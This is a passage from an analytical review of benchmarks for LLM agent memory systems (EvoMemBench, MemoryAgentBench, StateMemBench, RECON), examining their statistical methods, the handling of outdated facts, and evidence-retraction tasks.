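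- MemOS and MemoryOS, which keep memories in layers, much as an operating system manages storage
- AWM, which extracts reusable workflows from past attempts
- SkillWeaver, which writes skills as small programs
- AgentKB, which keeps a library of experiences that different agents can share
- MemEvolve, which revises its own memory structure in response to results

Memory systems did poorly at replacing outdated facts but were more useful for some kinds of tool use. The results for using knowledge from earlier episodes are harder to interpret.

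### 884 tasks in sequence

For this test, Wang and colleagues grouped CL-bench's tasks by context and kept the contexts with at least five tasks. This left 120 of the 500 contexts, with an average of 7.4 tasks each. Of these tasks, 306 are on procedures, 294 on domain knowledge, 257 on rule systems and only 27 on empirical discovery and simulation, a category where most contexts have too few tasks to qualify.

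A memory system starts each context with an empty store, so nothing it learned from a fictional legal code carries over to a drone manual. Before each task in that context, it adds whatever it has stored to the prompt, and the backbone answers. After the task, it updates the store from the record of that episode.

In the drone example from CL-bench, the model's delivery plan left out the mandatory request for airspace. After such a failure, ACE might write "Every flight plan must include an airspace request", which would help with the next delivery. BM25 would return the earlier plan, which still lacks the request.

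A memory system can store a useful lesson from a mistake only if something detects the mistake. Wang and colleagues say the memory update takes in the episode record or full trajectory, but they don't say whether that includes the grade. If it doesn't, the model has to find its own errors, and the memory system can easily store a wrong answer as a precedent.

### What each system sees

EvoMemBench indicates that its three models without memory had only the current task and its context in their prompts, although its label for them, "long-context LLMs", suggests that they also had all the earlier episodes.

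Wang and colleagues formally describe an agent as acting on the history of the current episode, the current observation and its memory. Without memory, the agent has only the current episode to act on. Wang and colleagues also reused each source benchmark's own code where possible. CL-bench supplies every task with the full context it needs.

The token counts in the appendix are consistent with this. Averaged over all 884 tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 6,100 tokens per task without memory and about 14,400 with BM25 retrieval, counting input and output together. A prompt that also held the earlier episodes would average more than 20,000 tokens, since a typical task has three or more episodes before it.

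(Even CL-bench's average input, at 10,400 tokens, is longer than DeepSeek's total. The 120 selected contexts must be shorter than average, unless something cut the prompts.)

The memory-free runs ignore earlier episodes altogether, so they are not full-context runs over the history. The memory systems have the manual or rulebook in the prompt every time, so memory can contribute only what earlier attempts revealed about how to use it.

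A memory system can contribute even less on some tasks. Dou and colleagues designed CL-bench's task sequences so that later tasks build on the standard solutions to earlier ones. Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* describes a data format in which a task's messages can include previous requests and the assistant's answers. The memory-free model therefore probably already sees the earlier questions with correct answers in these tasks. A memory system would then add the backbone's own attempts at the same questions, many of them wrong.

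EvoMemBench does not include a full-context run over the earlier episodes, so it can show whether a memory system is better than forgetting those episodes, but not whether it is better than keeping the whole transcript in the prompt. Such a run would have been feasible. CL-bench has at most 12 tasks per context, and 12 episodes of 6,100 tokens come to about 73,000 tokens, which fits within the 128,000-token budget that Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 elsewhere in the benchmark.

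### Easy, medium and hard contexts

Wang and colleagues sorted the contexts into thirds according to DeepSeek-V3.2's score without memory. These are the percentages of tasks that the three models and five of the memory systems solved:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no memory | 60.8 | 21.6 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no memory | 37.3 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 52.1 | 12.6 | 0.0 |
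| DeepSeek-V3.2 with BM25 | 47.2 | 13.8 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with embedding retrieval | 50.0 | 13.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with GraphRAG | 48.0 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with Mem0 | 44.6 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with ACE | 44.8 | 16.5 | 13.0 |

These scores are not comparable with those in the original CL-bench paper. Dou and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning solved 13.2% of all 1,899 tasks, whereas its average over the three tiers here is about 22%. The 120 contexts may be easier than the rest, or the grading may be more lenient.

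Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps more on difficult tasks but can hurt on easy ones. All thirteen memory systems scored lower than DeepSeek without memory on the easy tier and higher on the hard tier. The paper's explanation is that when the context already gives the backbone model enough information, memory adds irrelevant evidence or pushes the model towards an earlier case that doesn't match. On harder tasks, earlier experience supplies something the model would otherwise miss.

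This is plausible and fits the evidence that irrelevant text in the prompt can damage a model's reasoning. But the way the tiers were made would produce the same pattern even if memory had no effect.

### How the sorting creates the pattern

DeepSeek scores zero on the hard tier because of how the tier's contexts were selected. Its score on a context with about seven tasks is partly luck, so a context can be in the hard tier because its tasks are difficult or because DeepSeek happened to fail them on that run.

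If DeepSeek had a 20% chance of success on every task, it would fail all seven tasks in a context with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. It would therefore score zero on around 25 of 120 contexts. Those contexts would be no harder than the others, and DeepSeek would average 20% on them if it tried again.

Sorting those 120 identical contexts into thirds by their first score gives these expected results:

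| Tier | Run used for sorting | Second run, nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36.6% | 20% |
| Medium | 18.1% | 20% |
| Hard | 5.3% | 20% |

Because of regression to the mean, a memory system that did nothing would appear to add almost 15 points on the hard tier and subtract more than 16 on the easy one. Scores on the middle tier would barely change. The actual results show no clear pattern on the middle tier either, with six memory systems doing better than memory-free DeepSeek and seven doing worse.

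Real contexts do differ in difficulty. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash were not used to sort the contexts into tiers, yet both scored far lower on the hard tier than on the easy one. The distortion is therefore smaller than in the example, but we cannot tell from the published scores how much smaller.

Results probably vary from run to run. If EvoMemBench kept CL-bench's all-or-nothing scoring, a slightly different answer can turn a near miss into a pass. GPT-5.2 solved between 10% and 14% of the same 50 tasks in three runs listed by Tencent Hunyuan. That range understates the instability, because a model can solve six tasks in each of two runs without solving the same six. Similarly, Dou and colleagues found a spread of only 0.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 over three runs of the full benchmark, but its scores on individual contexts could still have been unstable.

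Gemini 3 Flash's score gives a rough idea of how a fresh attempt at the hard tier might do. Without memory, it averaged slightly less than DeepSeek over the three tiers but solved 7.8% of the hard tier, a higher score than nine of the thirteen memory systems. Gemini probably fails on somewhat different tasks from DeepSeek, so a second DeepSeek run might well score below 7.8%, though another zero would be surprising.

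Wang and colleagues did not include a control in which DeepSeek attempted the same contexts a second time without memory. With that control, they could have used one no-memory run to sort the contexts and the other as the baseline for the memory systems.

The existing runs could also provide a partial check. Memory is empty for the first task in each context, so any improvement there must come from chance or a change in the prompt. If memory is responsible for the gains, they should appear only after the first task and grow as the system works through the context. The published scores combine all the tasks in a tier, so they don't show whether this happens.

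On the hard tier, the memory systems also store mostly failed attempts, because DeepSeek fails at least 87% of the tasks whichever system it uses. A system can still learn from these attempts if it identifies them as failures, as ReasoningBank tries to do. BM25 only retrieves old text, yet it has the second-highest published score on this tier.

### One context decides the hard-tier ranking

The published overall scores are unweighted means of the four categories. ACE's hard-tier score, for example, is

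(2.9 + 33.3 + 8.1 + 7.8) / 4 = 13.0

for domain knowledge, empirical discovery and simulation, procedures, and rule systems. The 33.3% is much higher than the rest, and it comes from the category that has only 27 tasks over all three tiers.

Every system's score in this category is a multiple of 10% on the easy tier and of 11.1% on the hard tier, which implies that those 27 tasks consist of ten easy ones, nine hard ones and eight in between. ACE therefore solved three of the nine hard tasks. All nine must belong to the same context, because Wang and colleagues kept only contexts with at least five tasks.

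Each of the nine tasks changes a system's overall hard-tier score by 2.8 points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a domain knowledge task. ACE leads BM25 by 2.9 points, so the two would have been nearly tied if ACE had solved one fewer task in this context. Three successes in nine attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 70%.

Even the labels "easy" and "hard" mean little in this category, where DeepSeek solved one of the 27 tasks. The ten easy tasks must come from two contexts with five tasks each, since Dou and colleagues list no context here with more than nine. DeepSeek therefore apparently solved no tasks in three contexts, one labeled easy, one medium and one hard, so something other than the number of solved tasks must have determined their labels.

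The ranking changes when all three tiers are combined, as in the last column. Combining them removes most of the selection effect, because DeepSeek's average over all the contexts does not depend on how they were sorted.

| System | Hard tier, as published | Hard tier, without the small category | All tiers, without the small category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 6.1 | 8.2 | 28.7 |
| Embedding retrieval | 7.9 | 6.9 | 29.5 |
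| GraphRAG | 7.7 | 6.5 | 29.6 |
| AWM | 4.8 | 6.4 | 28.1 |
| ACE | 13.0 | 6.3 | 29.3 |
| BM25 | 10.1 | 6.1 | 29.1 |
| MemEvolve | 7.4 | 6.1 | 26.7 |
| MemOS | 6.8 | 5.4 | 28.0 |
| A-MEM | 6.7 | 5.3 | 24.5 |
| Mem0 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 26.7 |
| AgentKB | 3.6 | 4.8 | 25.8 |
| MemoryOS | 9.0 | 4.6 | 25.0 |
| SkillWeaver | 5.6 | 3.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, no memory | 14.4 | 11.7 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no memory | 7.8 | 6.7 | 24.5 |
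| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |

On the hard tier, ACE falls from first to fifth among the memory systems, MemoryOS falls from third to twelfth, and ReasoningBank rises from ninth to first. This new ranking isn't reliable either, since ReasoningBank leads embedding retrieval by about four tasks out of roughly 300.

Averaged over all three tiers, the memory systems score from 3.1 points below DeepSeek without memory to 2.0 points above it. With about 850 tasks, each average has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, or more if results within a context are correlated. No memory system is therefore clearly better than having no memory. The losses for A-MEM and MemoryOS are somewhat larger, but could also be due to chance.

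Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but they argue that the gaps they highlight are large and consistent across many subsets of tasks. ACE's lead on the hard tier does not hold in every category. In domain knowledge, the second-largest category, only MemoryOS scored lower than ACE.

### Which kind of memory works better

Comparisons between the memory systems are more trustworthy than comparisons with DeepSeek alone, because none of the memory systems' runs were used to sort contexts into tiers. Luck in DeepSeek's first run affects the baseline but doesn't favor one memory system over another.

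On the easy tier, again excluding the small category, BM25, embedding retrieval and GraphRAG scored between 63.0 and 64.0. The four general memory systems, Mem0, A-MEM, MemOS and MemoryOS, scored between 55.0 and 59.5. Either retrieval helped or the memory systems' notes did harm, and harm seems more likely when the model already has the original rules in its context. A note can restate a rule inaccurately or carry over a detail from another task, leaving the model with two conflicting versions. This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' finding that memory can hurt on easy tasks, at least for systems that rewrite what they store.

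ACE and ReasoningBank, which both distil attempts into lessons, also did worse than retrieval on the easy tier, scoring 59.7 and 57.0. On the medium tier they scored highest of all the memory systems, with 21.9 and 21.0, compared with about 18 for each of the three retrieval methods. Distilled lessons may therefore help more when the model struggles, but a gap of three or four points on this many tasks could be due to chance. The hard tier doesn't resolve this because, of the two, only ReasoningBank did better there than every retrieval method.

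Wang and colleagues also argue that the bottleneck is forming reusable knowledge, because storing more information does not help by itself. They point to rule systems, where ACE scored higher than any other memory system on all three tiers. This makes sense because the same rules apply to every task in a context, and a short playbook entry can state a rule in a ready-to-use form.

Only the medium tier gives the argument much support. ACE scored 24.0% on rule systems there, while the next-best memory system, MemEvolve, scored 18.9%. On the hard tier, ACE led ReasoningBank by 0.4 points, which is less than one task is worth. On the easy tier, ACE scored 74.9%, while DeepSeek without memory scored 75.7%. The playbook didn't help with easy procedural tasks, where ACE scored 46.2%, the lowest of any memory system.

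Changing the model had a larger effect than adding memory. GPT-5-mini's average over all tiers was 7.4 points higher than DeepSeek's, while the best memory system added 2.0. Wang and colleagues describe long-context models as highly competitive with memory systems throughout the benchmark, but GPT-5-mini received no long history in this test, so its advantage cannot come from using one. They did not attach memory to GPT-5-mini or Gemini, so it is unknown whether a stronger model would make better use of earlier episodes.

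GPT-5-mini used about 16,500 tokens per task, including its output. That is slightly more than DeepSeek with BM25 but less than DeepSeek with ACE (20,400) or Mem0 (22,200). MemOS used the fewest tokens of any memory system, 7,300, and its average was about the same as that of DeepSeek without memory. A-MEM used 31,800 tokens per task, five times as many as DeepSeek without memory, and had the lowest average of the thirteen.

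## MemoryAgentBench: reasoning from facts that have been replaced

In EvoMemBench's cross-episode test, the manual or rulebook stays the same from one task to the next. In real records, later statements sometimes overrule earlier ones, as when a budget is revised or a parcel is moved to another ship. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that includes a task about such replacements. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

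### A history in pieces

Hu and colleagues split long texts into chunks of 512 or 4,096 tokens and put each chunk in a short dialogue where a user asks the assistant to memorise it. The chunks arrive in order, and a memory system can update its store after each one. The questions come only at the end, so the system has to select what to store before receiving them. A model without a memory system keeps the chunks in its prompt and drops the earliest ones when its context window is full.

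The benchmark has 2,071 questions and tests four abilities:

- **Accurate retrieval:** finding particular facts in documents, chat histories and novels.
- **Test-time learning:** learning a task from examples in the history, such as sorting banking queries into 77 categories.
- **Long-range understanding:** summarising a novel or answering questions about a detective story.
- **Selective forgetting:** using the newest version of a fact when the history also contains an older one.

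To test selective forgetting, Hu and colleagues made the FactConsolidation task from MQuAKE, a dataset for testing edits to a model's knowledge. MQuAKE pairs true statements with invented ones that contradict them. They number the statements and always put the invented version after the true one. In the prompt, they explain that a larger number means a newer fact and instruct the model to answer from the list rather than from real-world knowledge. The longest list has 262,000 tokens, with 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions.

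### One example of each kind

Suppose a list contains these five statements, with thousands of others between them:

| Number | Statement |
|---|---|
| 212 | The Marlow compass was created in Norway. |
| 388 | The capital of Norway is Oslo. |
| 951 | The capital of Peru is Lima. |
| 4170 | The Marlow compass was created in Peru. |
| 6025 | The capital of Peru is Cusco. |

A one-hop question would be "In which country was the Marlow compass created?" Statements 212 and 4170 both answer it, and 4170 is newer, so the correct answer is Peru.

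A two-hop question would be "What is the capital of the country where the Marlow compass was created?" The correct answer is Cusco, which follows from statements 4170 and 6025. A model that uses statement 212 for the first hop will answer Oslo. A model that correctly identifies Peru but then uses statement 951, or its own general knowledge, will answer Lima.

The task is harder than most real updates, such as a client's new address, because the correct answers contradict what the model learned in training. But the serial numbers make it easier, because they show which fact is current, and people rarely label their messages that way. One reviewer called the task "boutique, somewhat fabricated" in the peer reviews on the 2026 conference page for Hu, Wang and McAuley's *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. Hu and colleagues replied that it is very hard to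 find naturally occurring histories of this length in which it is clear what a system should forget.

### The first results

In the 2025 tests on the longest list, GPT-4o answered 60% of the one-hop questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored 45% alone, 54% with a newer version of HippoRAG, 48% with BM25 and 18% with Mem0. No system scored above 7% on the multi-hop questions.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini have windows of 128,000 tokens, so their prompts contained only about the later half of the 262,000-token list. This may have hurt their scores less than it seems, because if the two versions of each fact are placed at random, the later half contains the new version of about three-quarters of the facts and the old version of only a quarter. GPT-4.1-mini had room for the whole list, but its one-hop score still fell from 72% at 64,000 tokens to 36% at 262,000.

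The output limit also matters, because Hu and colleagues allowed only 10 tokens for an answer. A non-reasoning model therefore had to work through the whole chain without writing out any steps, as in ImplicitHop. On a 6,000-token list, GPT-4o scored 92% on one-hop questions and 28% on multi-hop questions, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 100% and 80%. This shows that the short task is solvable, and reasoning probably explains much of o4-mini's lead. But at 32,000 tokens, o4-mini's scores fell to 61% and 14%.

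Stricter instructions made little difference. When Hu and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to overwrite the earlier fact whenever two facts conflicted, its one-hop score rose from 36% to 40% and its multi-hop score fell from 5% to 4%.

### The 2026 rerun

Wang and colleagues reran the retrieval and forgetting tasks in EvoMemBench with newer models. The memory and retrieval systems again used DeepSeek-V3.2. These are the percentages of correct answers:

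| System | Replaced facts, one hop | Replaced facts, several hops | Documents, one hop | Documents, several hops | Chat histories | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 | 58 | 94 | 77 | 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 24 | 85 | 73 | 62 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65 | 10 | 64 | 42 | 32 | 83 |
| BM25 | 54 | 7 | 73 | 55 | 50 | 89 |
| Embedding retrieval | 30 | 4 | 38 | 38 | 21 | 84 |
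| GraphRAG | 18 | 4 | 31 | 31 | 22 | 74 |
| Mem0 | 49 | 7 | 75 | 68 | 52 | 79 |
| A-MEM | 35 | 5 | 60 | 46 | 51 | 91 |

Gemini 3 Flash was far ahead on replaced facts, but even its score fell from 96% to 58% when questions needed several hops. Compounding errors explain only part of this drop. A model that gets each fact right 96% of the time would still answer 85% of MQuAKE's longest questions, which chain four facts, and Gemini's 58% is on a set that also includes shorter chains. The memory and retrieval systems all scored 7% or less on this set, and with 100 questions the differences between them could easily be chance.

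Old facts remain valid in the last four tasks in the table, which Wang and colleagues call retention tasks. BM25 beat DeepSeek without memory on all four, and Mem0 and A-MEM each beat that baseline on three. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing memory methods are better at retaining facts than at revising them.

However, DeepSeek's small context window probably explains much of its weakness on the retention tasks. The histories in these MemoryAgentBench tasks average 197,000 to 534,000 tokens, and DeepSeek-V3.2's window holds 128,000. About 65% of the text for the one-hop document questions would fit in that window, while BM25 could search all of it. DeepSeek answered 64% of those questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, whose window holds about a million tokens, beat every memory and retrieval system on all four tasks, although it is probably also a stronger model.

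The document questions also indicate that extra hops alone don't make retrieval fail. When those questions went from one hop to several, BM25's score fell from 73% to 55% and Mem0's from 75% to 68%. With replaced facts, BM25 fell from 54% to 7% and Mem0 from 49% to 7%. The two tasks differ in other ways, since general knowledge can help with questions about real documents but misleads a model when the correct answers are invented. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that combining several hops with replaced facts is especially difficult.

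### Why retrieval struggles with replaced facts

In the compass example, statements 212 and 4170 have the same length and differ only in the country, which the question does not name. BM25 would therefore give them identical scores if it ranked single statements. When it ranks whole chunks, their order depends on the unrelated statements around each one. Embeddings for the two statements differ slightly because Norway and Peru have different meanings, but the difference does not favour the newer fact.

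The model can compare the two statements' numbers if both are in the prompt. If the prompt contains only statement 212, nothing in it shows that the statement is out of date.

With two hops, the search also has to find statement 6025, which shares only one significant word with the question, "capital". Dozens of other statements about capitals match equally well. A system could search again for the country it found in the first step, but if it started from statement 212, which is outdated, it would search for Norway and find Oslo. The chain would be complete and consistent, but the answer would be wrong.

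Mem0's update step could avoid this by deleting statement 212 when statement 4170 arrives, but only if it finds 212 among thousands of similar statements. GraphRAG's summaries may leave out the serial numbers that show which of two conflicting links is newer.

Wang and colleagues think the main bottleneck is choosing which information to update or discard, rather than finding it. This is plausible, but they did not include an oracle run, which would show how often the backbone chooses wrongly when it has all the relevant statements. They also do not state the list length they used. If it was the longest one, DeepSeek without memory was missing about half the statements, so we also can't tell whether its 10% score on multi-hop questions reflects lost evidence or poor reasoning.

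### StateMemBench

A newer benchmark, StateMemBench, largely removes length as an explanation. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced it, with 322 questions on 234 invented conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. The 190 short conversations have about 3,000 tokens and one question each, and the 44 long ones have 7,000 to 15,000 tokens and three questions each.

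In one shopping conversation, a user sets a regular order of 10 snack packs a week and later remarks that two weeks therefore means 20 packs. Several sessions later, the user reduces the order to 7 a week. The final question is how many packs a two-week order needs. The correct answer is 14, but a model that repeats the earlier total will answer 20. (RECON has a related problem, conclusions that fall when their evidence is withdrawn, and MemoryArena has updated facts in tool-use tasks.)

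Fan and colleagues generate each conversation from a list of events, which a language model turns into dialogue. Software replays the events to compute the correct answer, as well as the answer a reader would reach by a shortcut, such as trusting the value mentioned most often. The grader can therefore distinguish shortcut answers, which Fan and colleagues call drift, from other mistakes. In 39 control questions, the earlier answer still stands, so a system that always prefers the latest mention will get them wrong.

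The scores below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning switched off. The last column excludes the controls and comes from the published scores for each question type.

| System | All 322 questions | 39 controls | Other 283 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context run | 14.9% | 64% | 8% |
| BM25 | 14.3% | 87% | 4% |
| Embedding retrieval | 20.5% | 100% | 10% |
| HippoRAG | 18.4% | 92% | 8% |
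| nano-graphrag | 18.3% | 95% | 8% |
| GraphRAG | 17.4% | 69% | 10% |
| LightRAG | 9.3% | 62% | 2% |
| Mem0 | 17.7% | 95% | 7% |
| A-MEM | 19.9% | 95% | 10% |
| StateMem (Fan and colleagues' own system) | 36.3% | 87% | 29% |

None of the four graph systems (HippoRAG, nano-graphrag, GraphRAG and LightRAG) answered more than about 10% of the other 283 questions. GraphRAG did better with Qwen-3.5-9B, a smaller model, scoring 22.4% over all questions. StateMem scored 23.3%, and the difference could be due to chance.

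The full-context runs did poorly even though the conversations are very short by modern standards. GPT-5.4-Nano had the best full-context score, at 27.7%. DeepSeek gave the drift answer to 64% of all questions.

These scores are low partly because, apart from the controls, Fan and colleagues kept a conversation only if Claude Haiku 4.5, with the full transcript in its prompt, gave the drift answer in at least three of five attempts. The benchmark therefore shows that most memory systems do not prevent this error, but it does not measure how often ordinary conversations cause it.

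### More passages, same mistakes

Fan and colleagues also varied the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 40. On a subset with a larger share of controls, BM25 scored 20% at every setting and Mem0 stayed between 25% and 27%. On LongMemEval, an older test of questions about chat histories, the same increase raised the score of embedding retrieval from 35.0% to 51.7% and that of Mem0 from 26.7% to 45.0%.

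The full-context run helps explain why retrieving more passages made no difference on StateMemBench. It amounts to retrieving the whole conversation, and it scored about the same as BM25. In the snack-pack example, retrieving more passages might add the message about 7 packs a week, but the message giving the total as 20 would still be there and would match the question more directly.

The problem also occurs in LongMemEval, a test that Fan and colleagues did not design. They used 306 questions from its oracle version, which supplies all the evidence, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of them. Two judge models both classified 16 of those failures as drift. That is only about 5% of the 306 questions, and human annotators tended to label fewer failures as drift than the judges did. The category includes overlooked facts as well as outdated ones. In one case, a user had three fish tanks but mentioned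 one of them only once, in passing, and the model counted two.

### What StateMem changes

StateMem calls a model after every conversation turn to store information as short notes, which can list the other notes they depend on. For example, when a user reduces a snack order from 10 packs a week to 7, the model marks the old note as replaced and adds a new one. Ordinary software then follows the links and flags the two-week total, which depended on the old number. The prompt for answering a question contains all the current notes and instructions to recalculate anything flagged.

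Notes alone scored 17.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, little better than a full-context run. Marking replaced notes raised this to 29.8%. The complete system scored 36.3%, but it scored 37.3% without the step that follows links and flags dependent notes, so that step did not help overall. Leaving out the instructions to recalculate lowered the score to 30.1%.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that StateMem counters the same shortcuts they used to build the benchmark, so its lead here is probably larger than it would be elsewhere. On LongMemEval it scored 65.6%, compared with 66.6% for a full-context run. It also requires many model calls, about one per turn just to write the notes for a conversation of 165 to 600 turns.

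A much simpler method did better on these short conversations. Fan and colleagues put the whole transcript in the prompt along with the retrieved passages, and had the model write out how each relevant value had changed before answering. It also had to follow rules such as preferring later values and recalculating totals. They compared this with a control prompt of the same format, in which the model merely summarised the relevant information first. These are the results on 60 questions with BM25 as the retrieval system:

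| Method | Qwen-3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages only | 20.0% | 21.7% |
| Full transcript, summary first | 31.7% | 48.3% |
| Full transcript, changes traced first | 56.7% | 70.0% |

StateMem scored 28.3% on the same questions with Qwen. So when the conversation fits in the window, a model can do better by working out the current facts from the full text when asked than by relying on notes it wrote earlier.

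This result also complicates Fan and colleagues' view that drift is not caused by a lack of reasoning. Their evidence is a test of 50 LongMemEval questions, on which DeepSeek scored 84% with reasoning off and 76% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not run StateMemBench with reasoning on. The large gains from writing out the changes suggest that a reasoning model might avoid many of these traps without a memory system, at least in conversations this short.

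## RECON: following chains of evidence through a case file

In StateMemBench, reducing a weekly snack order makes an earlier two-week total wrong. An investigation can contain hundreds of dependencies like this. If a laboratory admits that it contaminated a sample, investigators must work out which findings relied on that sample and which are still supported by other evidence. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning with 24 invented case files about crimes, medical accidents and financial fraud. Each file is 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long, so it fits in a modern context window.

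### How a case file is made

A case file is a log of about 800 dated entries covering 30 days, such as witness statements, lab reports and bank records. Before the text is written, a program builds the case as a dependency graph. It adds events and findings using rules that each list the facts they require and the facts they establish. When one entry establishes a fact that a later entry requires, the program adds an edge between them.

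The program also computes the answers to all 1,604 questions from the graph. Language models only turn the entries into prose, reword the questions and improve the wrong options. This keeps their reasoning mistakes out of the answer key, although a question can still be badly put. There are six types of question:

- **Chain reconstruction:** finding the steps of an evidence trail and putting them in order.
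- **Cascade propagation:** deciding which conclusions fall and which survive after some evidence is withdrawn.
- **Source conflict:** choosing between contradictory accounts by finding independent evidence.
- **Counterfactual reasoning:** working out what would have happened if a discovery had come earlier, later or not at all.
- **Temporal constraints:** combining parallel records, such as phone locations and door logs, to establish who was where.
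- **Temporal facts:** simpler questions about the order of events, which serve as a control.

Arya first had three models attempt every question without the case file, then dropped the 190 questions that at least two of them got right. That left 1,414 questions.

Accuracy counts only completely correct answers. A separate measure, Score, gives partial credit and subtracts 0.2 for a wrong choice among six options, so random guessing averages zero. Models may abstain, which gives a Score of zero and counts as a failure in Accuracy.

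### The smudged coffee mug

In one murder case, the police find a coffee mug containing residue at the victim's desk. Lab tests match the fingerprints on the mug to a suspect, Marcus Webb, and find cyanide in the residue. On day 11, it emerges that a detective smudged the prints while collecting the mug. The question is which conclusion this invalidates.

The smudged prints invalidate the fingerprint match, but the cyanide finding still holds because it has independent support from a chemical test, which the smudging did not affect. One wrong option is that both findings are compromised and all evidence from the mug should be excluded. A model that discards everything connected with the mug without checking what each finding relied on will choose this option.

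Deciding which conclusions to retract when evidence is withdrawn is an old problem in AI, as *PACMI* (2026) points out. Jon Doyle described a program for it, a "truth maintenance system", in 1979. If the dependencies between evidence and conclusions are written down, software only has to follow them from the withdrawn evidence and retract each conclusion that has no other support. A model reading a prose case file has to work out those dependencies first.

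*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, a memory system that tries to trace the consequences of a change by asking a model whether one statement would still hold if another no longer did. On 50 cases that its developers wrote, StateGraph's lead over their version of a rival system grew from 6.9 points for consequences one step away to 26.0 points for those at least three steps away.

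RECON's counterfactual questions use the same kind of dependency. One is whether Detective Ruiz would still have written the day 9 notes if the contamination had come to light on day 9 instead of day 11. The official answer is no, because the notes depended on the mug. But a reader could reasonably choose another option, that Ruiz would still have written the notes but they would have led to different conclusions. It is also unclear from the question whether the discovery came before or after the notes that day.

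Three human annotators checked each of 200 questions. Their majority answer matched the official answer 86.3% of the time. They flagged 13.2% of the questions as ambiguous, and these were concentrated in the counterfactual and cascade types.

### Which approach scored best

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate full-context model, at 22.4%. The best retrieval variant, an embedding search whose results a second model reranked, reached 14.5%. The best memory system was Supermemory, a cloud document store, at 15.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 54.6% in the oracle run, where it received the underlying graph instead of the prose file. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

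The lead of the full-context runs is smaller than these figures suggest. Arya tested eight models with the full file, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with retrieval and memory, and reported the average of the two. With the full file, those same two models averaged 17.8%. The table gives average Scores for these two models in every column:

| Task | Full context | Best retrieval variant | Best memory system | Oracle run |
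|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade propagation | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.71 (Supermemory) | 0.93 |
| Chain reconstruction | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 (Hindsight) | 0.83 |
| Source conflict | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.15 (Supermemory) | 0.95 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.21 (Supermemory) | 0.48 |
| Temporal constraints | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.16 (Mem0-Graph) | 0.34 |
| Temporal facts | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.18 (Supermemory) | 0.34 |

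Hindsight is a memory agent that consolidates what it stores, and Mem0-Graph is Mem0 with an added graph of entities and relations.

Arya compares family averages and finds that memory systems lead on cascades, retrieval on temporal facts and full context on the other four tasks. Retrieval leads on temporal facts because weaker models, such as GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 0.13, lower the full-context average. When both approaches use the same two models, full context scores slightly higher than even the best retrieval variant.

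Full-context runs used about 65,000 to 70,000 tokens per question, retrieval 7,500 to 9,000, and memory systems 3,200 to 8,400. The memory figures appear to cover only the answering stage, not the tokens used to process each file beforehand.

The two models also declined to answer 41–49% of questions when retrieval or memory gave them only part of the file, compared with 12–14% when they had the full file. When they did answer, they were right about 29% of the time with Supermemory and 20% with the full file. Supermemory could therefore be the better choice where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

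### Supermemory's lead on withdrawn evidence

All four memory systems scored at least 0.49 on cascades, while no full-context model scored above 0.36. Arya does not explain why. Supermemory's lead can't come from rewriting the record into notes, because in this test it stored every log entry whole and returned up to 50 per question. The retrieval variant with reranking also returned 50 whole entries but scored 0.28.

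Supermemory's published numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its Scores for crime, medicine and finance (0.30, −0.02 and 0.15) average 0.14, its six task Scores average 0.26, and its overall Score is 0.21. The question quotas are similar across cases, so these averages should nearly agree. For the other three memory systems, the domain average matches the overall Score, but the task average is higher. The cascade result may therefore be too high for all four.

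Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *MEME*, where six memory and retrieval systems, including Mem0, averaged 3% on cascading changes. In one example, a user says that a diagnosis of high blood pressure would mean switching to a particular medicine, and later reports that diagnosis. The system has to name the new medicine. GPT-4.1-mini also scored 3% with the whole 35,000-token transcript in its prompt.

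The question format probably explains part of the disagreement. In MEME, a system has to derive the new value itself and gets credit only if it also knew the old one. RECON often uses multiple-choice questions and gives partial credit. Recognising that a conclusion no longer holds is also easier than working out what replaces it.

Jung and colleagues traced how the six systems failed on one example. BM25 and three others never retrieved the message about the change. Embedding retrieval and Mem0 retrieved it, but the answering model repeated the old value. On a subset of the tests, a new prompt raised embedding retrieval to 34% and Mem0 to 12% by telling the model to identify the rule, check whether its source had changed, and only then answer.

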